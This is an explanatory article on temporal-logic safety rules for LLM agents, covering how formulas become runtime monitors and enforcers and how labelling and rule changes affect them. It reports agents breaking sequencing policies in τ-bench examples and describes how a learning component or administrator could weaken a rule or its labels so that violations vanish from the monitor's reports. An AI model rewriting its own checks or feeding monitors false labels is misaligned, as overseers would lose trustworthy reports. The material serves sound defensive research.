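# Temporal-logic safety rules at runtime: how they are enforced and how they are protected against change

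## Rules about sequences of events, and two ways they can fail

Temporal logic is a branch of formal logic for statements whose truth can change over time. The philosopher Arthur Prior developed its modern form in the 1950s to study tense, and since the late 1970s computer scientists have used it to write requirements for hardware and software. Many of these requirements concern the order of events. For instance, a program must open a file before reading from it, so whether a read is an error depends on what came earlier.

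Order matters in the same way for agents built on large language models, that is, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a customer database or a payment service. Take a customer-service agent that handles refunds. It may pay a refund only if it has verified the customer's identity and nobody has logged out since. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a single line of successive moments, the rule is:

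G(refund → (¬logout S verified))

In English, the rule is that whenever the agent pays a refund, a verification took place at or before that moment and no logout has followed it.

The example is simplified from τ-bench, a standard set of test tasks for tool-calling agents. τ-bench includes an online shop whose policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity, by e-mail address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this shop to test Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about sequences of tool calls.

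### Traces and operators

A trace, sometimes called a trajectory, is the sequence of events or states that a system produces as it runs. "Verified, refund, logout" is a short trace of the refund agent. The raw log contains database queries and function calls, and a procedure called the labelling function determines which of them count as "verified" or "refund".

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic to the study of software. Pnueli was interested in programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and respond to requests. The older idea of correctness was that a program gives the right answer when it stops, which does not fit a program that should never stop. He described a system by its possible states, a starting state and a transition relation, which specifies the states that may follow each state. An execution is then a sequence of states, and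 a requirement is a statement about that sequence.

LTL builds such statements from the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and a few operators for time:

- G p (always): p holds now and at every later moment.
- F p (eventually): p holds now or at some later moment.
- p U q (until): q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that.
- p S q (since): q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every moment after that, the present one included.

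Pnueli used only the future operators G and F, which he took from an existing tense logic. He left out the past operators because he found the future ones sufficient for his purposes. He also left out numerical deadlines, such as requiring a response within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. "Since" and "until" go back to Hans Kamp's 1968 doctoral thesis. The refund rule needs "since" because whether a refund is legitimate depends on what has already happened.

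Some short traces show how the formula behaves.

| Trace | Rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| verified, refund | kept | a verification precedes the refund |
| verified, logout, refund | broken at the third event | a logout came in between |
| verified, logout, verified, refund | kept | the second verification counts |
| refund, verified | broken at the first event | a later verification repairs nothing |
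| verified, refund, refund | kept | one verification covers both payments |
| verified, logout | kept | the rule never requires a refund |

The fifth line may surprise whoever wrote the rule. If the shop wants a fresh identity check for each payment, it needs a different formula. The formula also doesn't specify whose identity the agent must verify. Kamath and colleagues' rule for opening an order does: it requires that an earlier lookup by e-mail succeeded and that the user it returned owns the order. In plain LTL, the meaning of the single word "verified" has to include all of this.

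An "until" formula, ¬refund U verified, is a poor substitute, even though people would naturally say "no refund until verification". It restricts refunds only before the first verification, so it would allow a refund after a later logout. It also requires that a verification eventually take place, so a customer who never verifies their identity would breach the rule even if they never received a refund.

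### Safety and liveness

That last defect comes from mixing two kinds of requirement. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated them because their proofs use quite different techniques, and gave them the names they still have. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". His main example of safety was a pair of processes that share a buffer of limited size, where the first must never put a message into a full buffer and the second must never take one from an empty buffer. Termination is a liveness property. Lamport later described the distinction as one between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

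These were informal descriptions. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the exact version. They treat a property as a set P of infinite traces, namely those that comply; where a run ends, they repeat its last state forever. P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

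Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. The harm must be irremediable and occur at an identifiable point. A beginning that contains such harm is usually called a bad prefix, which *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) defines as a finite word that cannot be extended to an infinite word in the permitted set. Its example is a rule that permits only the sequence of all zeros and the sequence of all ones. Every other sequence contains 01 or 10 somewhere, which breaks the rule regardless of what follows.

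The refund rule is a safety property. If a trace breaks it, then at some moment the agent pays a refund while "¬logout S verified" is false. Whether that expression is true at that moment depends only on events up to then, so no later event can change it. The trace up to and including the refund is therefore a bad prefix.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β that puts αβ in P. Compliance therefore remains possible whatever has happened so far. This means a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no finite run can be a counterexample to it, as Kupferman and Vardi point out in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*.

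Two rules about answering requests differ in whether they set a deadline. The first, "every request is eventually answered", or G(request → F answer), sets none. Suppose a request arrives at step 5 and no answer has been logged by step 1,000,000. The rule has not been broken, because the answer may come at the next step. Any finite log can be extended to satisfy the rule, so it is a liveness property. Only an infinite run in which some request is never answered would break it, and nobody can observe an infinite run.

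The second rule is "every request is answered within 3 steps". With X for "at the next step", it becomes:

G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ XXX answer))

A request at step 5 now needs an answer at step 5, 6, 7 or 8. If none has come by the end of step 8, the rule is permanently broken, and the log up to step 8 is a bad prefix. The rule is therefore a safety property, even though it requires something to happen. The same is true if the limit is 300 steps or three million instead of 3. Anyone who needs a promise of service that can be checked at runtime must choose a limit, and may choose the wrong one.

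Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example, and ¬refund U verified splits the way they describe. Its safety part is that no refund comes before the first verification, and its liveness part is that a verification eventually takes place. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits this way. For a property P, let P̄ be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P, which is a safety property. Let L contain P and every trace outside P̄. Then P is exactly the intersection of P̄ and L. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. Either the prefix has a continuation in P, which L contains, or it is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside P̄ and therefore in L.

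A rule-writer can split a complicated requirement this way and give the safety part to a program that monitors the run. If an agent must obey forty safety rules at once, their conjunction is also a safety property.

### Checking a design, watching a run, stopping a violation

A rule can be applied to a system at three points, the earliest of which is before deployment. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, a program has a property if every trace it can produce lies in that property, and design-time verification attempts to prove this. Lamport attached an assertion to each arc of a program's flowchart and showed that no step of any process could make a true assertion false. Pnueli showed that for systems with finitely many states, a mechanical procedure can decide whether a rule of the form G(p → F q) holds. Both methods give results about all runs, including those that never occur in testing.

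Both methods start from a description of what the system can do next. For an agent driven by a language model, this description would have to list the tool calls the model might make after any possible conversation, and the only cautious assumption is that it might make any of them. On that assumption, the unguarded refund agent fails verification immediately, because it could pay a refund as its first action. Engineers can then hope to verify only the conventional software around the model.

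A monitor is a program that reads one trace as it grows and reports whether the rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. Standard methods can derive such a program from a formula. It needs only a view of the events, not a description of the system, and its verdict covers only the run it observes. For a safety rule, it can raise the alarm at the event that completes a bad prefix, but in the refund example that event is the payment, so the alarm comes after the money has gone.

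Enforcement acts one step earlier. An enforcer is a monitor that can also block, delay, replace or insert actions. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, keeps a trace of the agent's tool calls, their results and the relevant state of the tools. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C checks whether the trace would still comply with the rules if that call were added. If not, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to generate another. The check has to come before any action that is hard to undo, such as making a payment or disclosing someone's address.

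### Two ways protection fails

The first kind of failure is that the system breaks a rule that is in force. Kamath and colleagues describe a τ-bench task in which a user named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the agent's output against a written policy. The agent requested the order details without first establishing who was asking, and then disclosed them. In another task, a customer who had paid by credit card insists on a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model, attempted the refund even though its prompt contained a policy against it. These are single cases, selected by researchers presenting a rival tool, so they give no failure rate. They do show that a system can break a rule about sequences even when the policy is in its prompt or a second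 model checks its output against the policy.

In the second kind of failure, the agent behaves as before but someone changes the rule. The trace "verified, logout, refund" breaks the refund rule at its third event, but someone can remove that violation without preventing the payment. They can delete the rule, or weaken it by replacing it with one that permits additional traces. For example, the trace complies with G(refund → P verified), where P means "now or at some earlier moment", because this formula drops the condition about logging out. They can also keep the formula and reinterpret its terms, for example by changing the labelling function so that an expired session no longer counts as "logout". Comparing the old and new formulas would not reveal this last change.

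A correct enforcer does not protect against a weakened rule, because it applies whatever rule it holds. Its reports can also mislead, because recorded violations fall to zero both when the agent improves and when the rule is weakened until every trace satisfies it. The monitor reports compliance in either case.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, identifies this danger for systems that learn. In traditional runtime monitoring, the specification is fixed before the run, or people outside the system revise it when requirements change. If a learning component is allowed to rewrite the specification, it can eliminate violations by weakening the rule. A human administrator under pressure to reduce alarms can do the same. Protection depends on who has access to the rule and its labelling function, and on amendment rules, which fix who may change other rules and how.

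Some rule changes are warranted, so the simplest defence, forbidding all change, is too strict. Lanotte gives the example of a hospital monitor that requires a documented intervention within a set time after every alert about low blood oxygen. The hospital chose that time limit for a particular group of patients, staffing level and set of sensors. When these change, violations may start to accumulate. This may be because the limit no longer suits the ward or because patients are receiving worse care. The monitor alone cannot distinguish the two, so someone has to investigate before changing either the rule or the way the ward works.

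## How a formula becomes a monitor

A monitor has to decide after each event whether the trace so far has broken the rule. The standard constructions keep a summary of the past and update it at each event, because re-evaluating the formula on the whole log would take longer each time. The summary can be a few bits, a rewritten formula or the state of an automaton.

### Past-time formulas: a bit for each operator

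The refund rule allows a payment only while "¬logout S verified" is true. To know whether this expression is true now, the monitor needs the current event and the expression's value one event earlier. A verification makes it true. After any other event it is true only if it was true before and the event is not a logout. With sᵢ for its value at event i:

sᵢ = verifiedᵢ ∨ (¬logoutᵢ ∧ sᵢ₋₁), with s₀ = false

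The monitor raises an alarm whenever refundᵢ is true and sᵢ is false.

| i | Event | sᵢ₋₁ | sᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify | false | true | no alarm |
| 2 | refund | true | true | no alarm |
| 3 | logout | true | false | no alarm |
| 4 | refund | false | false | violation |

One bit is enough to check each refund, however long the run lasts. If the customer verifies again at event 5, the bit returns to true and the next refund raises no alarm, but the run still violates the rule because of event 4. To report whether the rule has ever been broken, a monitor needs a second bit that stays set after the first violation.

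*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) turns this recursion into a general procedure. Its generator takes a past-time formula and outputs the source code of a monitor. It numbers the subformulas so that every formula has a lower number than its parts. At each event, the generated code works from the highest number down to zero, so it evaluates a formula's parts before the formula itself. The code keeps two rows of bits, one for the current event and one for the previous event.

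A monitor for subformulas numbered 0 to m needs 2(m + 1) bits and takes time proportional to n · m to read n events. The paper's worked example has nine subformulas, so it needs 18 bits. Havelund and Roşu note that the code uses old values only for the temporal operators, so one bit per temporal operator is enough, or three bits in the example. They regard evaluating the basic terms as the part of the code that takes the most computation. For the refund agent, this means deciding whether an event counts as "verified".

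The designer also has to choose what the monitor assumes at the start of the trace. If s₀ = false, a monitor switched on mid-session will flag a refund for a customer who verified earlier. This is a false alarm, but it errs on the side of caution. Havelund and Roşu also define a "weak since", which is true if its first part has held from the start of the trace. With a weak since, the refund rule would let the agent pay a customer who never verified, as long as nobody had logged out.

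A rule about the future can often take a past-time form. Section 1's deadline rule required an answer within 3 steps of each request. With Y for "at the previous step", it becomes:

G ¬(YYY request ∧ YYY ¬answer ∧ YY ¬answer ∧ Y ¬answer ∧ ¬answer)

In words, no request ever goes three steps without an answer. The first events need care here too, because Havelund and Roşu assume that the system had always been in its first state before monitoring began. A run that opens with a request would then set off the alarm immediately, because the request would seem to be three steps old. If Y is instead false at the first event, the formula works as intended.

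Every safety rule that LTL can express can be rewritten as "always" followed by a past-time formula, but the result can be much longer and harder to read. People usually state duties in terms of the future, as in "answer within three steps", so a monitor that accepts future operators directly is convenient.

### Progression: rewriting the rule after each event

Researchers in automated planning developed a method called progression, in which the monitor's memory is a formula. The formula starts as the rule, and after each event the monitor rewrites it to state what the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* uses rewriting to monitor programs. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use progression to monitor language-model agents.

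If prog(φ) stands for the result of rewriting φ after the current event, the rules are:

- A basic term p becomes true if it holds of the event, and false otherwise.
- prog(¬φ) = ¬prog(φ)
- prog(φ ∧ ψ) = prog(φ) ∧ prog(ψ), and likewise for ∨
- prog(X φ) = φ
- prog(G φ) = prog(φ) ∧ G φ
- prog(F φ) = prog(φ) ∨ F φ
- prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The rewriting rule for G splits "always φ" into a part about the present event and the same requirement for the rest of the trace. The rule for F keeps "eventually φ" as a requirement unless the present event fulfils it. After each rewriting, the monitor simplifies the result, for example by reducing "true ∧ φ" to φ and "false ∧ φ" to false. If the whole formula becomes false, the trace has broken the monitored rule, and if it becomes true, no later event can break it.

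In its forward form, the deadline rule R is G(request → within3), where within3 stands for answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ XXX answer. The formulas within2 and within1 are the same with one and two fewer steps. If the first event is a request, "request" is true, so the implication reduces to what remains of within3. Its "answer" becomes false and every other part loses one X, which leaves within2.

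| Step | Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | within2 ∧ R |
| 2 | search | within1 ∧ R |
| 3 | request | answer ∧ R |
| 4 | answer | R |

At step 3 the first request has one step left, and the new request adds within2. An answer at the next step would satisfy both, so a good simplifier drops the weaker condition. If the fourth event were another search, "answer" would become false, and so would the whole formula. The violation would therefore occur at the step where the deadline expires.

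The remaining formula lists the open obligations, which is useful to a person reading the log. It also shows a gap in the rule. The single answer at step 4 settles both requests, because nothing in the formula matches an answer to its request.

Progression has two practical weaknesses. Without simplification the formula keeps growing, since the rule for G adds a new part at every event. And simplification can miss a violation that is already certain. Suppose a shop has two rules, that every approved refund is eventually paid and that nothing is paid after a fraud alert:

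G(approved → F paid) ∧ G(fraud → G ¬paid)

If a fraud alert follows an approval with no payment in between, the monitor is left with "F paid ∧ G ¬paid" together with the original rules. No continuation can satisfy this, but neither part reduces to false. A monitor that uses only the rewriting rules will therefore report "undecided" until somebody makes a payment, and forever if nobody does. To detect the conflict, it would have to test after every event whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied, which can be hard to compute.

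### Automata with three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, do that computation once, before the run. They keep the ordinary syntax of LTL and give a formula φ one of three values on a finite trace u, a scheme they call LTL₃:

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- undecided, in all other cases

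"False" therefore means exactly that u is a bad prefix. A trace with the value "true" is called a good prefix. The monitor is a finite-state machine, and its construction has six steps:

1. Take φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite graph whose arrows carry events, and it accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace passes through marked states infinitely often.
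3. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept at least one infinite trace.
4. Treat those states as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. It now accepts u exactly when some continuation of u satisfies the formula.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to one definite next state. A state of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one.
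6. Run the two side by side as a single machine and merge the states that behave alike.

The verdict is false when the automaton for φ rejects the trace so far, because no continuation can satisfy φ. It is true when the automaton for ¬φ rejects the trace, because no continuation can violate φ. While both automata accept, the verdict is undecided. Step 3 detects the conflict between paying an approved refund and freezing payments, because no infinite continuation can meet both requirements. The monitor reports the violation at the fraud alert, the first event that makes it inevitable.

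Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising, written ¬spawn U init. Section 1's formula ¬refund U verified has the same shape, and its monitor has three states. It starts in "undecided" and moves permanently to "true" at a verification, or to "false" if a refund comes first. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report a new session as a success or a failure before anything had happened.

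Under the same definition, however, the monitor for the full refund rule can never report "true", since a logout and a refund could always follow. An agent that complies for a year still gets the verdict "undecided" after every event. For a safety rule, "undecided" therefore means that no violation has occurred so far.

This construction can produce a very large machine. Step 2 can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can add a second exponential. For a formula of length n, the worst case is on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, and Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need a doubly exponential number. Once the machine is built, it makes one transition per event. The past-time recursion also does a fixed amount of work per event for a given formula, but it stores only its current k bits instead of building a table of up to 2ᵏ states.

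The tool by Bauer and colleagues avoids the second exponential blow-up by not carrying out step 5 in advance. During the run, it keeps the set of states that the smaller, nondeterministic automaton could be in and updates that set at each event. This saves memory but adds some processing time per event.

The worst case seems to be rare among rules that engineers write. Bauer and colleagues tested their generator on 97 usable LTL formulas from a well-known collection of specifications that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had gathered from real projects. For 54 of them, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula, and every monitor was smaller than the Büchi automata it came from. These were mostly short formulas following common patterns, so the result doesn't cover a long policy compiled into a single formula. An engineer with forty safety rules can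 avoid one large monitor by running forty small ones, but a conflict between two rules will then go unnoticed until one of them is broken.

### Rules that no finite trace can settle

For the other 43 formulas, the generator produced a single-state machine that always outputs "undecided". This output is correct, because no monitor can determine whether formulas of this kind are satisfied or violated.

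Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave the usual definition of monitorability in 2006. A formula is monitorable after a finite trace u if some finite continuation of u leads to a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call u an ugly prefix if no such continuation exists, and call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Monitoring can stop after an ugly prefix because it can no longer produce a verdict.

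The rule "every request is eventually answered", G(request → F answer), fails this test from the start. As explained in Section 1, any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. It can also be continued in a way that breaks the rule, with another request that is never answered. No finite trace is therefore a good or bad prefix, so every finite trace, including the empty one, is ugly.

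Some rules can be monitored even though they are not safety rules. For "eventually a verification takes place", a monitor can report "true" as soon as the verification happens. Bauer and colleagues also give a monitorable formula for which neither violations nor successes always show up in finite time. *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, from the documentation of the temporal-logic software library Spot, instead equates monitorable properties with safety properties. Its example, the rule that yellow never directly follows red, becomes a two-state machine. The machine has no transition for a yellow directly after a red, so it signals a violation by getting stuck.

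A formula can be monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition even if its monitor never detects some violations. One example is "the agent never leaks data, and it eventually finishes the task", G ¬leak ∧ F done. This is monitorable because after any trace without a leak, a leak could still occur and would prove a violation. But an agent that never leaks and never finishes also breaks the rule, and its monitor reports "undecided" forever. *On monitoring linear temporal properties* accordingly classifies formulas by whether they allow positive verdicts in finite time, negative ones, or both. For a rule meant to protect something, the negative verdicts matter, and only a safety rule guarantees one for every violation.

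### Clock time, data values and margins

Plain LTL counts steps and knows a fixed list of terms. Real policies mention minutes and particular customers. Metric first-order temporal logic adds both. "Metric" means that an operator can carry a time interval, and "first-order" means that terms can have variables and that the formula can range over all their values. The refund rule can then require a verification of the same customer, at most 15 minutes old:

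G ∀c (refund(c) → (¬logout(c) S[0, 15 min] verified(c)))

The variable also fixes the deadline rule. In G ∀r (request(r) → F[0, 10 s] answer(r)), each request needs an answer with that request's own number, so one answer can no longer satisfy two requests.

David Basin's group at ETH Zurich built MonPoly, a monitoring tool for this logic. MonPoly extends the recursion of the past-time monitor from bits to tables. For the refund rule, the table lists the customers who count as verified and the time of their latest verification. A verification adds or renews a row, a logout deletes one, and rows expire after 15 minutes. A refund to a customer not in the table is a violation, and the tool reports the customer.

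For a future operator such as F[0, 10 s], MonPoly waits until the interval has passed before giving a verdict on the earlier moment. It therefore doesn't allow unlimited future intervals. A monitor that gets the time only from event timestamps can't detect an expired deadline until a later event arrives, so a system that produces few events should send it regular clock signals.

The tables also restrict the logic. The expression ¬verified(c) on its own is true of infinitely many values of c, which no table can list, so MonPoly accepts a negation only where another part of the formula limits the possible values. Memory use now grows with the number of customers and the number of events inside the time interval, instead of staying constant.

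Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is meant for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or speed. Its basic terms are inequalities such as "x ≥ c". Later researchers added a robustness score, which measures by how much a rule holds or fails. The score is positive if the rule holds and negative if it is broken. For "x ≥ c", the score at a given moment is x − c. Negation reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest score in its interval, and F takes the largest.

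Suppose a ward requires that whenever a patient's blood oxygen falls below 90 per cent, it returns to at least 90 within three minutes. The formula is G F[0, 3 min](oxygen ≥ 90). The readings, taken once a minute, are 95, 88, 86, 87, 92 and 94. For each minute, F takes the highest reading from then until three minutes later and subtracts 90. The score is the lowest of these results, which is +2, at the second reading, where the highest value in the window is 92. With a limit of two minutes, the highest value in that window is 88 and the score is −2. The rule with the three-minute limit held by only two percentage points, which a monitor with yes-or-no verdicts would not have shown.

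The score also has limits. A single moment determines it, so a two-point dip that lasts a second can score the same as one that lasts an hour. A formula that combines oxygen levels with heart rates compares percentage points with beats per minute, so the result depends on how the author scaled them. An event that either happens or does not, such as a refund to an unverified customer, has no natural margin to measure.

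Plain LTL cannot express rates, which is a more serious gap. An operator may want a rule that fewer than 5 per cent of tool calls in the past hour have failed. To check this rule, a monitor must compare the number of failed calls with the total, and both can grow without limit because an hour may contain any number of calls. Any LTL formula has a monitor with a fixed, finite number of states, and such a monitor cannot make this comparison.

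LTL can express a limit on failures over a fixed number of calls, but writing the formula is impractical. "At most 5 of the last 100 calls failed" rules out every combination of six failures, and there are 1,192,052,400 ways to choose six calls out of a hundred. A programmer would use a queue and a counter instead. Basin's group later extended MonPoly's logic to cover such rules by adding operators for counts, sums and averages. An LTL formula also applies to only one trace at a time, so it cannot require that two customers in the same situation get the same treatment.

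### When several agents run at once

All of these constructions assume that events arrive in a single sequence, but there may be no such sequence when several agents work in parallel and exchange messages. A combined log must place one agent's test before or after another agent's security scan even if neither influenced the other. *Non-Sequential Theory of Distributed Systems* (2019) argues that words such as "last" then refer to a position in the log that has nothing to do with cause and effect. It proposes describing a run by a partial order instead, in which one event precedes another only if the first could have influenced the second.

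Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, builds a monitor on this idea. His example is a team of coding agents. A TestRunner tests a proposed change to a program, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure, the scan is clear, and both results concern the version now on the table. For the TestRunner, the condition is:

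@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The new operator is @, and @A(φ) means that φ holds at the latest event of agent A that the deciding agent can know about through a chain of messages. @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event. "Since" keeps its usual meaning but applies to the history of a single agent. Whenever the TestRunner starts on a new version, it sets its status to "pending", so a pass for the old version no longer counts.

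Each agent runs its own part of the monitor. It keeps a vector clock, which is a list with one number for every agent, recording how many of that agent's events it knows of. Next to each number it stores the truth values of all subformulas at the latest of those events, and the values of the variables that the formulas mention. The updates go as follows:

1. An agent that sends a message attaches its clock and its stored values.
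2. The receiver compares the clocks entry by entry. Where the message is ahead on some agent, the receiver copies that agent's values and the higher number.
3. The receiver adds one to its own entry, updates its local data and evaluates every subformula with the one-step-back recursion.

An old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information, because its clock is not ahead.

Suppose the TestRunner starts a test, records a pass and reports it to the Committer. It then finds a failure in a further check and sends an update. If the Committer makes the merge decision before the update arrives, it has information about only three TestRunner events. The condition was true at the third event, so the Committer merges. When the update arrives, the clock advances and the condition becomes false, but the merge has already happened. Bollig notes that a monitor reading a single log ordered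 by send time would have blocked the merge.

In this example the agents followed the rule but still merged a faulty change. Causal past logic evaluates a decision by what the decider could know at the time. A central log would do better only if every agent waited for it to be complete before acting, which would slow them down and make them all depend on one component. For an irreversible action, a designer can instead make the Committer ask the TestRunner for its current status and wait for the reply. The Committer then has more recent information, although a failure could still turn up after the reply.

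If no TestRunner event has reached the Committer, every expression of the form @TestRunner(φ) is false. A guard that requires a passing result therefore blocks the merge, as it should. But a guard that requires only that no failure is known, ¬@TestRunner(status = failed), is true in the same situation and allows the merge.

Bollig proves that the value an agent computes at each event equals the value the logic assigns to the formula at that event, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The theorem covers the algorithm but not the Python prototype, and it assumes that every message arrives with the values its sender attached.

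The monitor's measured overhead is small in the code-review example, which has four agents and 16 subformulas. The monitor takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The added data grow with the number of agents and the size of the formulas. In a separate test with a fixed formula, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message. The heaviest case, with 8 agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, took about 3 milliseconds per message event and added 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and sending the data, but they are still short compared with a language model call, which usually takes seconds.

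Such formulas are easy to get subtly wrong. Bollig had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra write, in three separate runs, a workflow in which one agent had to check another's test history. In one run, the coding agent placed "since" outside the @ operator, so the formula followed the history of the agent that was deciding instead of the agent that had run the tests. The coding agent found the mistake through tests it had generated and corrected the formula. All three final versions gave the right result on each of the 27 possible histories of three status updates.

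## From raw events to the terms of a formula

The monitors of Section 2 read terms such as "verified" and "refund", which the labelling function derives from the history of function calls, database replies and messages. A monitor's verdict is about these labels, so it holds for the real events only if the labels are right. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never wrongly reports a violation or a success, but their proof assumes that the labelling function assigns no wrong term and omits no relevant one.

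### Who writes the entry behind a label

Several kinds of log entry could make "verified" true for the refund agent.

| Entry that sets "verified" | Who writes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The message "I have confirmed your identity" | the language model | the model may have checked nothing |
| A call to the customer lookup tool | the language model | the lookup may have failed |
| A reply from the lookup tool without an error code | the shop's software | the reply may be that no such customer exists |
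| A database record linking this session to the owner of the order | the shop's login system | a thief may be using the owner's password |

Suppose the shop relies on replies without an error code, and its lookup tool returns "no such customer" as an ordinary reply. A caller gives a made-up e-mail address and asks for a refund.

| i | What happens | Label | sᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup finds no customer and returns an ordinary reply | verified | true | no alarm |
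| 2 | The agent pays the refund | refund | true | no alarm |

The monitor has applied its formula correctly, but the agent has paid someone whose identity nobody checked. The fault is in the code that sets "verified", so a proof that the monitor is correct would not reveal it.

A wrong label can hide a violation or cause a false alarm, depending on the term. Under the refund rule, a false "verified", a missed "logout" and a missed "refund" can all hide violations, while the opposite errors can cause false alarms. A missed "refund" hides a single payment, but the "since" operator keeps a false "verified" in effect until the next logout, so one bad label at the start of a session can hide every violation in it. A cautious designer therefore requires strong evidence for "verified" and accepts weak evidence for "logout".

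Keeping the model from writing the entries that the rules depend on also helps. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each proposed tool call against rules with past-time operators. Before each decision, LeanGuard derives its labels from the application's own database, so a tool reply containing "the customer has already approved" does not change any label. A customer's consent counts only once, and only for the exact action, arguments and database state that the customer saw.

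Even so, wrong labels got through in their tests. A language model stood in for the screen where customers confirm an action, and it sometimes generated incorrect confirmations. LeanGuard then allowed calls that satisfied its own rules but broke the written policy. Sankar and colleagues found such cases when they audited 88 episodes that a judge model had flagged. The audit also found mistakes by the judge, so the error rate of the confirmations can't be calculated from these episodes.

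Missing data can also cause monitor errors. If the session service is down, the log contains no logout, and a simple labelling function will treat "¬logout" as true. LeanGuard distinguishes a false term from one it cannot evaluate, and it fails closed, refusing the call if it cannot evaluate a term that the decision depends on.

The designer also has to decide whether "refund" becomes true when the shop sends the payment order or when the bank confirms it. If the connection breaks in between, a label set only on confirmation never appears, and the agent may pay again. LeanGuard records a call before the tool runs and keeps the record while the outcome is unknown, so a rule that allows only one refund already counts that call.

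### Labels read from records and labels judged by a model

A program can read some labels directly from structured data. A call to the shop's refund tool, with an order number and an amount, is a refund, and the program labels it the same way every time. This works less well when the effect of a call depends on free text. A shell command is a well-formed tool call whether it lists files or deletes them. LeanGuard blocks tools whose effects it cannot model. Calls to such tools made up 13 per cent of those it stopped during simulated attacks in DTap, a set of test environments for attacks on agents.

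Other terms need judgement. One of Alamdari and colleagues' example rules requires a customer-service agent to greet the customer warmly before going further. No log field records warmth, so a person or a language model has to decide whether the greeting was warm.

A small error rate in such judgements adds up over a long trace. If each event is independently mislabelled with probability e, a trace of n events contains at least one wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

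| Events in the trace | e = 0.1% | e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% |

A wrong label does not always change a verdict. For example, a false "verified" does no harm if no refund follows. But if violations are rare, even a few label errors can cause most of the alarms. If one session in a thousand contains a violation, and one in a hundred sets off an alarm because of a wrong label, about ten out of every eleven alarms are false. In practice, label errors are seldom independent. A labelling function that misreads one kind of reply will misread it every time, which concentrates the errors in certain sessions and makes them easier to find and fix.

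The alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rule in English, and ask whether the agent broke the rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods on logs from a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a simulated science laboratory. Small models that only labelled events, with a progression monitor doing the temporal reasoning, detected violations more accurately than the largest models judging whole logs by themselves. Giving the judging models correct labels for every step did not reliably help them. Much of their difficulty therefore came from reasoning about order and time. In a separate test on artificial traces, smaller models began to fail on "A happens and later B happens" once about ten steps separated the two events. Frontier models handled that rule but lost accuracy over long gaps when the formula was more complex.

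The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. The reference answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower its score. The monitor also started from correct formulas, and a program could read the true state of each game. A shop that has only a written policy and a customer's messages has neither the formulas nor such a program.

### From a written policy to a formula

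Someone who turns the identity policy of τ-bench's online shop into a formula has to choose the terms, decide whether a confirmation still counts after a logout, and exempt the lookup that confirms the identity. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a similar checklist to assess formulas written by language models. It covers the terms, the temporal operators and their scope, and any implication or ordering between conditions and responses. A formula passes if it means the same as the requirement, even if it is written differently from the reference formula.

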